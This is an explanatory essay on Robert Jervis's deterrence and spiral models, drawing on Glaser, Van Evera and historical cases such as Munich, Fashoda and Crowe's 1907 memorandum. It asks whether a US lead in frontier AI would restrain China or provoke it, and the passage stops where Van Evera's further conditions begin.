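# Does a state's AI lead restrain its rivals or provoke them? Jervis's deterrence and spiral models

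## Two ways a rival can read a state's strength

The deterrence model and the spiral model are two accounts in international relations of how a state responds to an adversary's strength. In the deterrence model, wars start when an expansionist state doubts that its opponent can or will resist, so strength and firmness keep the peace. In the spiral model, conflict grows between states that fear each other, and one state's strength confirms the other's fear and provokes a hostile response. The American political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, reissued in 2017). Jervis wrote only of "deterrence", but teachers have since used "deterrence model" for convenience, as in the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*.

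Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time, raises the old question again. Suppose one state is clearly ahead (the usual example is the United States, with China behind it). Should the leader expect the trailing state to become more cautious, or to try harder and trust it less? Much policy depends on the answer. If strength restrains rivals, a government can make itself safer by widening its lead. If strength provokes them, the trailing state expands its own programme and becomes more suspicious, which offsets part of the leader's gain and may leave the leader less safe than it was.

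Jervis did not think the question had a general answer. In his 1976 book, he called the other side's intentions a major determinant of what threats achieve, according to Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, a set of study notes with page-by-page quotations. The two world wars are the standard illustration. Jervis compared them in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Threats bred insecurity and then war in 1914, while twenty-five years later a British policy of conciliation, which took full account of Germany's supposed security needs, also ended in war. He conceded that the history of 1914 is ambiguous and that historians still dispute it. The MIT handout lists four possibilities. Threats and concessions may both improve the other side's behaviour, both may worsen it, threats may work where concessions backfire, or concessions may work where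 threats backfire. The choice between threats and concessions decides whether a policy succeeds only in the last two cases.

A lead differs from a threat in that a government makes threats on purpose, whereas a lead is a standing condition that its holder may never mention. But Jervis thought that a condition could alarm people too. According to another passage in Domsalla's notes, American statesmen after 1945 could not see that their country's huge power was a "standing threat" to much of the world, even when they used it for others' good.

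### No world government, and the security dilemma

Both models start from anarchy, which in political science means the absence of a world government. States can sign agreements, but no higher authority enforces them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained the resulting problem with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts, and each would rather eat stag than rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to chase one too, since otherwise he will go hungry. The hunters may therefore fail to get the stag even though they all want it. Similarly, states that would all prefer mutual disarmament may stay armed because each fears being the only one to disarm.

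Jervis found the same reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, wrote that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built a line to Seistan, while Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no net gain. Nicholson concluded that, on balance, Britain should build. Jervis noticed that Nicholson never considered the case in which neither side built. Nicholson also didn't explain why a railway was defensive in British hands and offensive in Russian ones.

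Jervis (2001) pointed out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that even a state that is certain of its neighbour's good intentions today cannot rule out that they will change. The state also cannot credibly guarantee its own good behaviour in the future.

Anarchy creates the security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. John Herz, who coined the term, described in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) how groups build up power to escape the power of others, frighten those others into preparing for the worst, and so have to build up more. The English historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea at about the same time. He wrote in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) that people at war see only the enemy's sins, and that historians, long afterwards, find a "terrible predicament" behind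 a fight between two parties that were each half right. Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion. Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of his thought.

Jervis's 1978 article points out that a householder can bar the windows and alarm only burglars, but states have few measures of that kind. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same ships could raid a coast, cut off trade or isolate a colony. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged this half correct. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but Britain could already seize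 German colonies and trade in any quarrel, and the Germans knew it, whatever the British intended. The NonZero Newsletter quotes a line from Jervis's 1976 book saying that states that seek the ability to defend themselves "get too much and too little". They get too much because they can now attack, and too little because others arm in turn.

A spiral can start without anyone making a mistake. The political scientist Charles Glaser, who has done much to rework Jervis's models, argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that the security dilemma is the rational foundation of the spiral model. Misunderstanding then speeds the spiral up.

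Scholars disagree about how severe the security dilemma is. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face it and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Jervis thought its severity varied, depending above all on how badly a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with a stable government, so it could watch disturbances on the Continent fairly calmly and wait to see which states were dangerous. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, so it interfered in its neighbours' affairs to protect itself. Leaders' beliefs about their own vulnerability matter as much as the facts. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was secure enough to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while advocates thought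 that a Soviet bomb first meant almost certain catastrophe.

Jervis thought that when a state is safe because it has more power than others, the more vulnerable states grow apprehensive and acquire arms. The stronger state has a base from which to exploit its neighbours and little to lose if cooperation breaks down. His view differs from what the British case might suggest, which is that a very strong state calms everybody else because it is safe. His argument from incentives doesn't show how large the reaction would be, but it bears directly on any state that hopes to be safe by being far ahead.

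### What the rival wants and what it expects

A security seeker is a state that wants to keep what it has and would take risks only out of fear. An expansionist state, which Glaser calls "greedy", wants more than it has for reasons other than safety. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) sets out the standard advice that a government should deter a greedy state but, when facing an insecure one, must take the security dilemma into account before it acts.

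Nazi Germany was clearly expansionist, since its leaders risked the survival of the state for a chance to remake the world. Most cases are less clear. Jervis observed in the 2001 article that almost every state would take a little more if it could do so without loss or risk, so the useful test is how much it will sacrifice or risk to expand. Some states also expand to feel safe. Japan's leaders in the 1930s expected a war with the West and wanted to control the raw materials of China and Southeast Asia before it came. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis found it hard, even in retrospect, to think of a way anyone could have made Japan secure.

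A rival also judges both a state's capability, meaning what it is able to do, and its resolve, meaning its willingness to accept losses rather than give way. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Western leaders took the attack as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Jervis wrote half a century later that it now seemed clear Stalin had authorised the invasion only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. Stalin could have believed this even if he thought the United States was strong enough to do so. An AI lead, whether in models, chips or military use, is primarily a lead in capability. Chinese leaders could fully accept that the United States has such a lead and still doubt that it would fight over Taiwan.

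Deterring a state means persuading it not to do something it has not yet done, while compelling it means making it stop or undo something it is already doing. The United States is trying to deter an attack when it commits to defending South Korea, and trying to compel when it uses sanctions to make North Korea give up nuclear weapons. Compelling is usually harder, because the target has to back down publicly. Threats can also backfire. Jervis argued that if security guarantees and conciliation could end a nuclear programme like North Korea's, then sanctions and threats will probably strengthen the drive for weapons, because the target will take them as confirmation that the United States is a menace.

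The distinction matters for AI because China already has a frontier AI programme. An American government that hopes its lead will keep China from starting a war wants to deter. Using that lead to make China slow down or give up its own AI development would be much closer to compelling, which is harder.

Reassurance is the effort to convince a rival that the state will leave it alone if it behaves, for instance by promising not to strike first. Deterrence depends on reassurance, because a rival that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back. Jervis argued that threats and promises both have to be contingent, so that the other side believes it will be punished if it crosses the line, and only then. In practice, the advice to threaten and the advice to reassure often conflict. Jervis noted that Thomas Schelling, the economist who helped found both deterrence theory and the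 theory of arms control, stressed reassurance when writing about arms control and the danger of appearing weak when writing about deterrence. Reassurance can also be dangerous for a state if the rival it conciliates is an aggressor.

### Three things "restraint" can mean

The claim that a lead restrains a rival can mean that the rival does not attack. It can also mean that the rival does not respond to the leader's strength by putting extra money or a crash programme into its own military or technology. Or it can mean that the rival does not come to think worse of the leader and its purposes. Jervis's 2001 account of the security dilemma describes the opposite of the last two. States that face a seeming threat acquire arms and allies, and they come to see the first state as hostile.

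Those reactions often go together, but they need not. A state can arm without thinking worse of its neighbour, because it cannot know who will govern there in ten years. It can also grow more hostile without building new weapons, for example when they would take resources from pressing needs at home. Jervis expected the security dilemma to affect a state in that position less strongly. The risk of attack can even rise as counter-arming falls. A trailing state that has given up hope of catching up may stop competing and consider a preventive attack, using force or sabotage now because it expects to be weaker later.

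During the Cold War, the Soviet Union never attacked the United States or its European allies, but it built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and for most of the period its leaders assumed the worst about American aims. Whether it was "restrained" therefore depends on whether the question is about attack, arms or its view of American aims. Whether American strength kept the peace is a separate and much-debated question.

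The same could happen with AI. Suppose Chinese leaders become convinced that American forces with better AI would win a war over Taiwan. Within a year, they might put off any attack, spend much more on chips and data centres, and decide that Washington means to keep China down. The deterrence model would be right about the attack, and the spiral model about the spending and distrust. Evidence that China has raised its AI spending would not count against the claim that an American lead deters war, and years of peace would not show that China had stopped racing or begun to trust the United States. The discussion below therefore specifies what a rival is restrained from: attacking, counter-arming, or taking a more hostile view of the leader.

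## The deterrence model and the spiral model, premise by premise

Jervis set out both models in the third chapter of his 1976 book. Stephen Van Evera, the MIT political scientist who named the "deterrence model", later condensed them in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout. In his summary, both models begin with a government that wants a rival to behave better but chooses a policy that makes the rival behave worse. The mistaken policy is concession in the deterrence model and punishment in the spiral model.

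### The deterrence model

The deterrence model has five premises:

1. The rival wants more than it has openly asked for, and it knows this.
2. It does not know how much its opponent will tolerate, so it makes a limited demand to find out.
3. It assumes that the opponent has guessed its real aims. If the opponent gives way all the same, the rival concludes that its threats worked.
4. It makes further demands, with further threats behind them.
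5. When the opponent finally decides to resist and says so, the rival does not believe the warning. It goes too far, and war follows.

The prescription is to stand firm from the start, because threats are safer than concessions.

Most of the argument depends on how the rival explains a concession. A state that thinks its claim is just can take a concession as an admission that it was right, and demand nothing more. A state that knows it is demanding more than it is owed will assume the other side conceded out of fear. Van Evera allowed an exception for aggressive states whose leaders do not see themselves as aggressors, such as Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II. He thought concessions might be the safer policy towards such states.

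In his 2001 article on the Cold War, Jervis cites a rare example of direct testimony about a rival's reasoning. In 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American correspondent that Western concessions would lead only to further Soviet demands.

The political scientist Paul Poast, summarising Jervis's chapter, compares the deterrence model to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Both would rather swerve than crash, so a driver with a record of swerving encourages the other to keep going, and they crash because of a misjudgement about resolve. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, added that at least one side must also have committed itself irrevocably, because there need be no war as long as either side can still back down at the last minute.

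How much a concession damages a state's reputation is uncertain. In the early 1980s, Jervis admitted in *Deterrence and Perception* that scholars knew remarkably little about it. They did not know whether a reputation for resolve belongs to a leader, a regime or a country, or how quickly it fades. After the American defeat in Vietnam, European allies expressed doubts about American promises, but Jervis saw no sharp change from the years before. An observer might equally have been impressed that the United States had fought for so long over a country of little intrinsic value to it.

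The standard case for the deterrence model is Munich. In September 1938 Britain and France agreed to let Germany annex the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, which Hitler had called his last territorial demand in Europe. In March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Britain then promised to defend Poland, and Hitler attacked Poland anyway. The concession had also made Germany stronger, because many of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications were in the Sudetenland. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout warns against giving away such assets, because a rival that can take more may decide that it wants more.

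Munich is good evidence that concessions failed with Hitler, but much weaker evidence that firmness would have kept the peace. Jervis thought that the appeasers completely misread Hitler, but that their critics also failed to see that only a war would stop him. If Britain and France had understood him, they would have fought earlier, when the balance of forces favoured them, and might have won quickly. Jervis noted that deterrence could have worked under almost no account of Hitler except that of the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who portrayed him as an opportunist whom Western statesmen misled by giving way.

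According to Jervis, Hitler expected Britain and France to fight in September 1939 but doubted that they would carry on once Poland had fallen. His doubt was plausible. In the spring of 1940, while France was collapsing, the British cabinet spent two days debating whether to open talks with Germany. To deter Hitler, Britain would have had to convince him beforehand that it would keep fighting after losing the opening campaign. A government can display its ships and aircraft, but it has no comparable way to show how it will behave after a defeat.

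Firmness worked at Fashoda. In 1898 a small French expedition occupied this village on the Upper Nile, a region that Britain was determined to control. Britain insisted that the French leave, and after some weeks in which war seemed possible, they did. The Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe (1907) argued in *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* that Britain had readily accommodated French demands since 1882, and that one French government after another had taken to "squeezing" it for more. The French foreign minister therefore thought British opposition was half-hearted, and nearly blundered into war. France was sullen for a time afterwards but then behaved more correctly, and in 1904 the two countries settled their colonial disputes in the agreement known as the Entente.

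Fashoda shows that a firm refusal need not start a spiral, even when it humiliates the rival. It is much less clear whether firmness also produced the later friendship. The Entente came six years later, and at the start of the same memorandum Crowe attributed it to a policy of give and take, the French foreign minister's good sense and King Edward VII's tact. Britain stood firm and later bargained, so we cannot tell from this case what firmness alone would have achieved. France also gave up only a remote outpost, and a state with more at stake might not have withdrawn.

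### The spiral model

The spiral model starts with two governments that would both settle for what they have:

1. Each government knows that its own aims are defensive.
2. With no world government to protect it, each takes measures for its own safety that also make the other less safe.
3. Each thinks that circumstances forced these measures on it, and assumes that the other side understands this.
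4. The other side does not understand it. Frightened or angry, it arms or makes threats in reply.
5. The first government can see no innocent reason for this reply and takes it for unprovoked malice. It decides that its earlier measures were too mild, and adds to them.
6. The other government reasons in the same way, until two states with only minor differences are close to war.

The prescription is the reverse of the deterrence model's. Conciliation is safer than threats.

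Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* discussed a "spiral of misperception" as early as 1968. The idea drew partly on Lewis Fry Richardson's mathematical theories of self-reinforcing arms races. Richardson described an arms race as what "people would do if they did not stop to think", and Poast thinks Jervis seized on this line. In the 1976 book, Jervis concluded that the main thing these people failed to think about was themselves. A government that sees a rival arming infers that the rival is aggressive. It does not apply the same reasoning to its own arms, according to Domsalla's notes on the book.

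Van Evera's MIT OpenCourseWare handout breaks the error into steps. Leaders think wishfully about their own conduct and so underestimate how aggressive it is. To the extent that they notice the aggression, they blame the situation, especially the other side's behaviour. (Psychologists have found that people commonly explain their own actions by circumstances and other people's by character.) The leaders then assume that the rival sees their conduct the same way. When the rival objects, they conclude that it knows it is in the wrong and is objecting only to see whether anyone will challenge it.

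That conclusion is almost exactly the deterrence model's picture of an aggressor. Governments on both sides of a spiral will therefore usually believe that the deterrence model describes their situation. Their leaders may sincerely say that the rival is probing for weakness, but they would say so whether or not it was true.

The Korean War illustrates every step. As American troops moved towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed that the advance had given it no reason for alarm, so they could explain the intervention only by China's unremitting hostility. Jervis found the same pattern in other governments. India's leaders saw China's point of view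 clearly in 1950, but when China attacked India in 1962, they thought the attack was unprovoked and concluded that future cooperation was impossible.

Jervis also quoted an argument for arming that leaves out the rival's fear. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson and later an assistant secretary of defense, said that Americans should build up their arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Soviets were aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted some money. The argument is sound if a peaceful rival ignores the build-up, but if the build-up frightens that rival into arming, it does much more harm than wasting money.

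Threatening acts are also easier to notice than friendly ones. A new weapon or an occupation makes news, whereas restraint doesn't happen on a particular date. American statesmen drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War, or from its signing of the 1955 treaty that ended the occupation of Austria. Jervis judged that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. He gave two exceptions. In the 1930s, British appeasers thought German hostility came largely from a fear of encirclement, in effect applying the spiral model to Hitler. Before the 1973 war, Israel thought Egypt feared an attack. He believed that the leaders in both cases were partly applying lessons from their previous war.

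### Spirals with and without misperception

An abstract of Jervis's pages on the spiral in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* attributes the spiral to anarchy and to the fixed image that leaders form of their own intentions and their rivals'. Jervis did not say exactly how these two causes fit together. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complained that this omission had stunted research, and he distinguished three kinds of spiral by what triggers them.

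Some spirals result from the security dilemma alone. A state knows that its measures will threaten others and expects a hostile reply, but it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera called this "spiral as tragedy". Better information would not help, because nobody is misinformed. In the 2001 article, Jervis described a version that is especially hard to escape, the "deep" security dilemma. If each of two states feels secure only when it has the larger army, they cannot both be secure, even if both would gladly give up any hope of expansion. On one reading, the Cold War was like this, because both sides agreed that their social systems could not coexist indefinitely. If so, conciliation could not have produced a better relationship.

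Another kind of spiral comes from a false belief about how states respond to threats. Leaders who expect other countries to "bandwagon", or side with whoever threatens them, use threats to win compliance. But most states "balance", or arm and find allies against the threat. The leaders then decide that they were too gentle and threaten more. Van Evera's examples are Wilhelm II, the American air force general Curtis LeMay and Japan's wartime prime minister, Hideki Tojo. An earlier example comes from Crowe's memorandum, which says that before the war of 1866 Prussia bullied the smaller German states, firmly expecting them to follow it for the sake of peace and quiet. When the war came, nearly all sided with Austria.

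The third kind of injury is unintentional and comes from ignorance of what the rival cares about. Van Evera's examples include the American advance towards the Yalu and Wilhelm II's failure to realise that Britain had a vital interest in preventing any one state from dominating the European continent. School histories that omit what a nation did to its neighbours make this mistake more likely, because they leave its people baffled by the neighbours' grievances. Van Evera's remedy is to study the rival's interests and to be honest about one's own past. A government that threatens on purpose needs to learn instead that threats usually meet resistance.

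Van Evera preferred to reserve "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception fuels and to call the tragic ones "security dilemma" conflicts. Glaser applies "spiral model" to both, and Andrew Kydd has since proved with a formal game that fully rational states can spiral. The distinction matters because a leading state can end a spiral based on misunderstanding by explaining its intentions convincingly, but even an honest explanation leaves most of the problem in place if the leading state's strength would endanger the trailing state under a future government.

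The two models overlap in one case. A state may bully another because it thinks the other's leaders are cowards, an opinion it may have formed because they once gave way. The bullying provokes resistance, as in the spiral model, but an earlier concession led to it, as in the deterrence model. Van Evera expected such spirals to run slowly or not at all, because the bully knows it is doing harm and the victim's resistance soon shows that its leaders are not cowards.

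Rising hostility alone is not evidence for the spiral model. Relations between the United States and Japan worsened steadily through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Both sides misperceived each other many times, but Jervis argued that their exchange of threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan do so. Historians have disagreed about whether the Seven Years' War also arose from an existing conflict. Patrice Higonnet thought that Britain and France had not wanted war and had escalated a trivial quarrel. Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America had been at stake from the beginning, and that the first moves were small only because each side expected to win easily.

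### Crowe and Sanderson on Germany, 1907

In 1907 two British officials drew different conclusions from the same record of German conduct. Much of their argument concerned Morocco. Under the Entente of 1904, Britain accepted that Morocco lay in France's sphere of influence. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told his parliament that Germany had no objection. A year later, France's ally Russia was losing a war against Japan. The Kaiser landed at Tangier to support Moroccan independence, and Germany demanded an international conference. The French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, resigned under the pressure. At the conference in Algeciras, Spain, most of Europe opposed Germany, and it backed down.

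Crowe compared German policy since 1890 to that of a professional blackmailer. A victim who pays gets a short peace and then a larger demand, until someone firmly refuses. He wrote that Britain should always treat Germany courteously but stop making one-sided concessions. He added that relations had been free of direct friction since Algeciras, where Britain had stood by France.

The comparison is a plain statement of the deterrence model, but Crowe was less certain about Germany than it suggests. He thought Germany might be deliberately aiming at political dominance and supremacy at sea, or might have no such plan and simply be promoting its trade, culture and influence wherever a peaceful opportunity arose. He did not find it easy to choose between these hypotheses. Even the German fleet did not settle the matter, because under either hypothesis Germany would be wise to build as powerful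 a navy as it could afford.

Crowe answered that Britain did not have to choose, because a Germany that drifted into dominance would be as dangerous as one that had planned it, and the drift could turn into a plan at any stage. This is a good argument about how dangerous Germany might become, but it is much less useful for predicting how Germany would respond to British firmness, which is where the two models differ. Crowe did see part of the difficulty. He wrote that a British attempt to dictate the size of Germany's fleet was the step most likely to make Germany persevere with its shipbuilding. But he also thought Germany was most likely to see the contest as hopeless if it was certain that Britain would keep its lead by building two ships for every German one.

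Thomas Sanderson, recently retired as the Foreign Office's senior official, replied on 21 February 1907. Eric Fleury and Holly James quote his central objection in an essay on the website Classics of Strategy. A country that treats every change as a chance to gain, Sanderson wrote, is hardly more open to criticism than one that treats every change as a menace to its interests. He was asking his former colleagues to look at Britain's conduct as well as Germany's, which governments in the spiral model fail to do.

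The two sides disagreed about what Bülow's 1904 speech had meant. *The Transformation of the Foreign Office 1900-1907* (Corp, 1976) prints the exchange. Sanderson took the speech as an invitation to Britain and France to discuss their agreement with Germany whenever it affected German interests. If so, Germany had been reasonable, the others had ignored it, and the landing at Tangier was a protest. Crowe's colleague Louis Mallet saw no invitation. In his view, Bülow had said that Germany had nothing to complain of, and changed his tone only after Russia's defeat at Mukden left France exposed. Mallet thought the French had always been willing to talk and the Germans had not.

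Crowe attached to Sanderson's paper a note that his colleague William Tyrrell had written in 1906. He evidently thought it supported him, though it has elements of both models. Tyrrell argued that the Entente had taken the Germans completely by surprise, that they had read more into it than it contained, and that they had decided to probe how strong it was. Probing fits the deterrence model, but Tyrrell thought the Germans were doing it because they suspected that the agreement had a "point" against them, which is a motive from the spiral model. He hoped they would calm down once they had satisfied themselves that the agreement was innocent.

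One of the supposed facts was false. According to Corp, Charles Hardinge, Sanderson's successor, told colleagues that Germany had tried to organise a European coalition against Britain during the Boer War. In fact Russia had made the proposals, with French support, and Corp concludes that Hardinge knew this and lied. Sanderson had believed the Kaiser's account, which was closer to the truth. Corp was struck by how readily the others accepted Hardinge's story, which fitted their existing belief that Germany was hostile. Corp found no evidence that Sanderson ever saw the others' replies to him.

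Nobody has settled the argument since. Fleury and James describe two schools of thought about Crowe. One holds that he foresaw the conflict with Germany and that the government acted on his advice too late. The other holds that his memorandum helped cause the conflict by making hostility to Germany a habit in the Foreign Office. Jervis, writing eight decades after the exchange, thought it was still impossible to be sure whether British policy had rested on a correct view of Germany. However, he leaned some way towards Crowe's practical conclusion. In his view, Germany was so powerful, restless and fearful that it was a menace even if it did not seek domination, and Britain could not have risked letting it win another European war, whatever its aims.

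### Where the models disagree, and where they do not

Jervis thought that people who argue heatedly for the deterrence model or the spiral model mostly disagree about a particular state's intentions, not about how states behave in general. Intentions are hard to establish even with the archives open, partly because the answer can change with each further question about why a state acted. Jervis gave the example of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. If Khrushchev placed them there to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union, his motive was defensive. Later research suggested that he also wanted to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which looks offensive. But he seems to have wanted that to shore up East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, which looks defensive. Governments have sometimes resorted to asking their rivals directly. The United States asked Stalin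 about his intentions soon after the Second World War, and the British often discussed asking Hitler about his.

The models also differ on what a rival infers from firmness. In the deterrence model, the rival learns that its opponent has recognized its aggressive aims and will resist, so it gives up. It may be disappointed, as France was after Fashoda, but it knows it was asking for too much and does not conclude that the opponent is planning to attack. In the spiral model, the rival had no such aims, so it cannot explain the firmness as a response to its own aggression and concludes that the other state is hostile.

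In the deterrence model, a rival takes a concession as proof of fear and asks for more, while in the spiral model it becomes less afraid and has less reason to arm. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout points out that a strong state is more likely than a weak one to think its threats produced a rival's concession. If the United States eased its export controls on AI chips while it was well ahead of China in computing power, Chinese leaders would have some reason to doubt that fear had produced the change. They would have less reason to doubt it if China had nearly caught up. On this argument, a leading state that wants to conciliate should do so while its lead is large.

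In both models, a rival responds to the other state's strength, and its response depends on what it believes about that state. Misjudgement can lead to an avoidable war in either model. Neither is meant to cover every case, and Jervis thought the two world wars only roughly fitted the models they had inspired.

Jervis's warning about overconfidence also applies to both models. In a passage that Domsalla quotes, he told policymakers to work out how a rival will respond if their image of it is right, and how it will respond if that image is wrong. The best policy would be firm enough not to tempt an aggressor and reassuring enough not to frighten a state that only wants to be safe. Twelve years after the book appeared, Jervis wrote that neither governments nor scholars had fully worked out how to construct such a policy.

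## How the rival's motives decide which model applies

Jervis thought that the dispute between the deterrence and spiral models is mostly about a particular rival's intentions, and if he was right, neither model is a general law. He already held this view in 1968, when the rival was the Soviet Union. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, he criticised the spiral theorists for basing much of their case on the assumption that fear of the West explained Soviet behaviour, for which he thought they gave little or no evidence.

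Charles Glaser described the two camps in GW Research (2011), a George Washington University magazine. Cold War "hawks" thought the Soviet Union was determined to change the status quo, so they wanted more American military strength to deter it. "Doves" thought it was mostly insecure and was reacting to American threats, so they wanted policies that would calm it. Glaser thought a debate about China was beginning to follow the same pattern.

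The deterrence and spiral models differ on more than the rival's intentions. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, pointed out that people often mistake the deterrence model for deterrence theory as a whole. The model includes assumptions about how expansionist a rival is and how it will interpret a concession, which the theory largely leaves open. The model also assumes that the two states have few interests in common, that the rival knows its opponent has no aggressive aims toward it, and that a state that gives way on one issue loses credibility on others. Whether credibility carries over in this way is a question about states in general, so two American officials could agree completely about what China wants and still disagree about whether easing chip export controls would make Chinese leaders doubt the American commitment to Taiwan.

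### Four kinds of rival

Glaser's 1992 article separates two questions that the original models run together: whether the rival is expansionist, and whether it is insecure. A state can be both, either or neither, which gives four types:

- A secure security seeker wants nothing more and feels safe. Firmness has nothing to deter. It wastes money, and enough of it could make the rival insecure.
- An insecure security seeker is the rival in the spiral model. Firmness adds to its fear, so it arms and becomes more hostile. Its opponent may still need to deter it, because a frightened state sometimes starts a war to protect itself.
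- A secure expansionist state is the rival in the deterrence model. It does not expect an attack, so credible firmness holds it back without frightening it much.
- An insecure expansionist state wants more than it has and is also afraid. Firmness deters it and provokes it at the same time.

These motives vary in degree. Glaser also noted that insecurity is hard to put on a single scale, since it isn't obvious whether a minor threat to a vital interest is worse than a major threat to a lesser one.

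Jervis's models leave out the secure security seeker and the insecure expansionist state. Leaving out the first matters little, because such a state is unlikely to cause a war. Glaser thought the second was the most important gap in the original models. Japan may have been an insecure expansionist state when it attacked Russia in 1904. According to Jervis, the Japanese army put the chances of winning at fifty-fifty, and the navy expected to lose half its ships. Japan attacked anyway, partly because its military position was getting worse and partly because a victory would give it more influence over its neighbours. Russian reinforcements in the Far East would have made a Japanese victory less likely, but they would also have given Japan more reason to fight soon.

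Glaser listed several ways insecurity makes war more likely. Insecure states are less willing to compromise in political disputes, use more confrontational tactics in crises, and have more reason to consider preventive war. Firmness towards an insecure expansionist state therefore has opposite effects on the risk of attack. It lowers the risk by reducing what the state can hope to gain by fighting, and raises it by making the state more afraid of what will happen if it waits. The theory does not determine which effect is larger.

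The kind of strength matters a great deal. Suppose Chinese leaders want Taiwan out of national pride and also fear for the survival of their nuclear forces. American AI that helped Taiwan's defenders find and sink landing ships would make an invasion less attractive without making China itself less safe. American AI that could track China's missile submarines would frighten Chinese leaders much more and do less to protect Taiwan's beaches. Glaser similarly advised that a state facing an insecure rival should usually avoid offensive military doctrines, though he allowed exceptions. For instance, a government that wanted to compel a rival might frighten it on purpose and then offer to remove the threat in return for compliance.

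A leading state can also change which type of rival it faces. In 2011 Glaser thought that China and the United States were both fairly secure, because the Pacific Ocean lay between them and both had nuclear weapons, though he called Taiwan the most volatile point in the relationship. An American AI lead that put China's nuclear forces at risk would take away much of China's security. If China had been a secure security seeker, it would become an insecure one, and if it had been a secure expansionist, it would become both insecure and expansionist, the hardest type of rival to handle.

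Evidence of expansion does not settle which type a state is. Some historians argue that Germany wanted to expand and provoked the First World War deliberately. Glaser replied that this would show only that the war was not an accident. To discredit the spiral model, they would also have to show that insecurity did not make Germany want the war. Even the state itself sometimes has trouble telling the two motives apart. Glaser suggested that a government that is bad at examining its own policies may justify seizing territory as self-defence and come to believe it. It may also overestimate the danger it faces because it does not see that its own expansion united its enemies.

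A policy that provokes a rival can still be the best one available. Glaser accepted that the military benefits of competing sometimes outweigh the political harm, most obviously when a rival's misperceptions are so severe that war will come anyway. He later argued more generally, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, that if a state's situation really requires a build-up, building up is its best policy even if it leads to war. But he did not think this justified most arms races. In his 2011 essay, he judged that Germany's naval race with Britain, Japan's naval competition with the United States in the 1930s, and the American decision to build multiple-warhead missiles all left the states that began them less secure.

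### Factions inside the rival

In Jervis's models, the rival state draws conclusions from its opponent's behaviour as if it had a single mind. Glaser proposed that firmness and conciliation may work mainly by changing who has power in the rival's government, which can happen without anyone there changing their opinion. If the other side builds new weapons, hard-liners can say they predicted it, while moderates who promised that restraint would bring restraint cannot point to any results.

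Glaser allowed one exception, in which moderates persuade their colleagues that the other side may only be reacting to their own country's earlier build-up. He doubted they could keep them persuaded for long unless the other side soon made some gesture of restraint in return.

Glaser's evidence came largely from the Soviet Union. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that contacts between Soviet civilian reformers and Western Europeans who favoured non-offensive defence had influenced Mikhail Gorbachev's policy on conventional forces. The earlier case of Nikita Khrushchev, who cut Soviet forces in the mid-1950s, is more doubtful. Evangelista asked whether the Eisenhower administration had helped to defeat Khrushchev's disarmament efforts. William Taubman, whom Glaser also cited, thought American policy had been correct, given how belligerent Khrushchev's own policies were.

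Opinion in the leading state can shift in the same way. Glaser thought even if the Reagan and Bush administrations had continued to prefer intense competition, changes in American public opinion would have weakened their case for it.

An American ban on chip exports gives Chinese officials who want the state to pay for a domestic chip industry a stronger argument against those who would rather buy chips abroad. Chinese policy could then change sharply even if no official changed their mind about the United States. This would look like a spiral from outside. But reassuring the officials who were already hostile would not reverse it, whereas a concession that their opponents within the government could claim credit for might.

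Foreign governments should not expect to steer these arguments much. Domsalla quotes a passage in which Jervis warned that leaders overestimate their influence when a rival is wavering between helpful and harmful courses. In a later essay, Jervis suggested that a state's foreign policy may respond more to its own domestic politics than to other countries' actions. If so, an AI lead may do little to restrain or provoke the trailing state. Its leaders might spend heavily on AI for economic growth or prestige, and cite the American threat to help justify the budget.

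Glaser found it harder to say what a state should do if hard-liners actually take over. He thought becoming firmer would probably backfire if the rival's institutions were bad at understanding why other states act as they do.

### Van Evera's further conditions

Van Evera's MIT OpenCourseWare handout gives four conditions that determine whether threats or concessions work better. All four apply to a state that trails in AI, though he did not write about AI.

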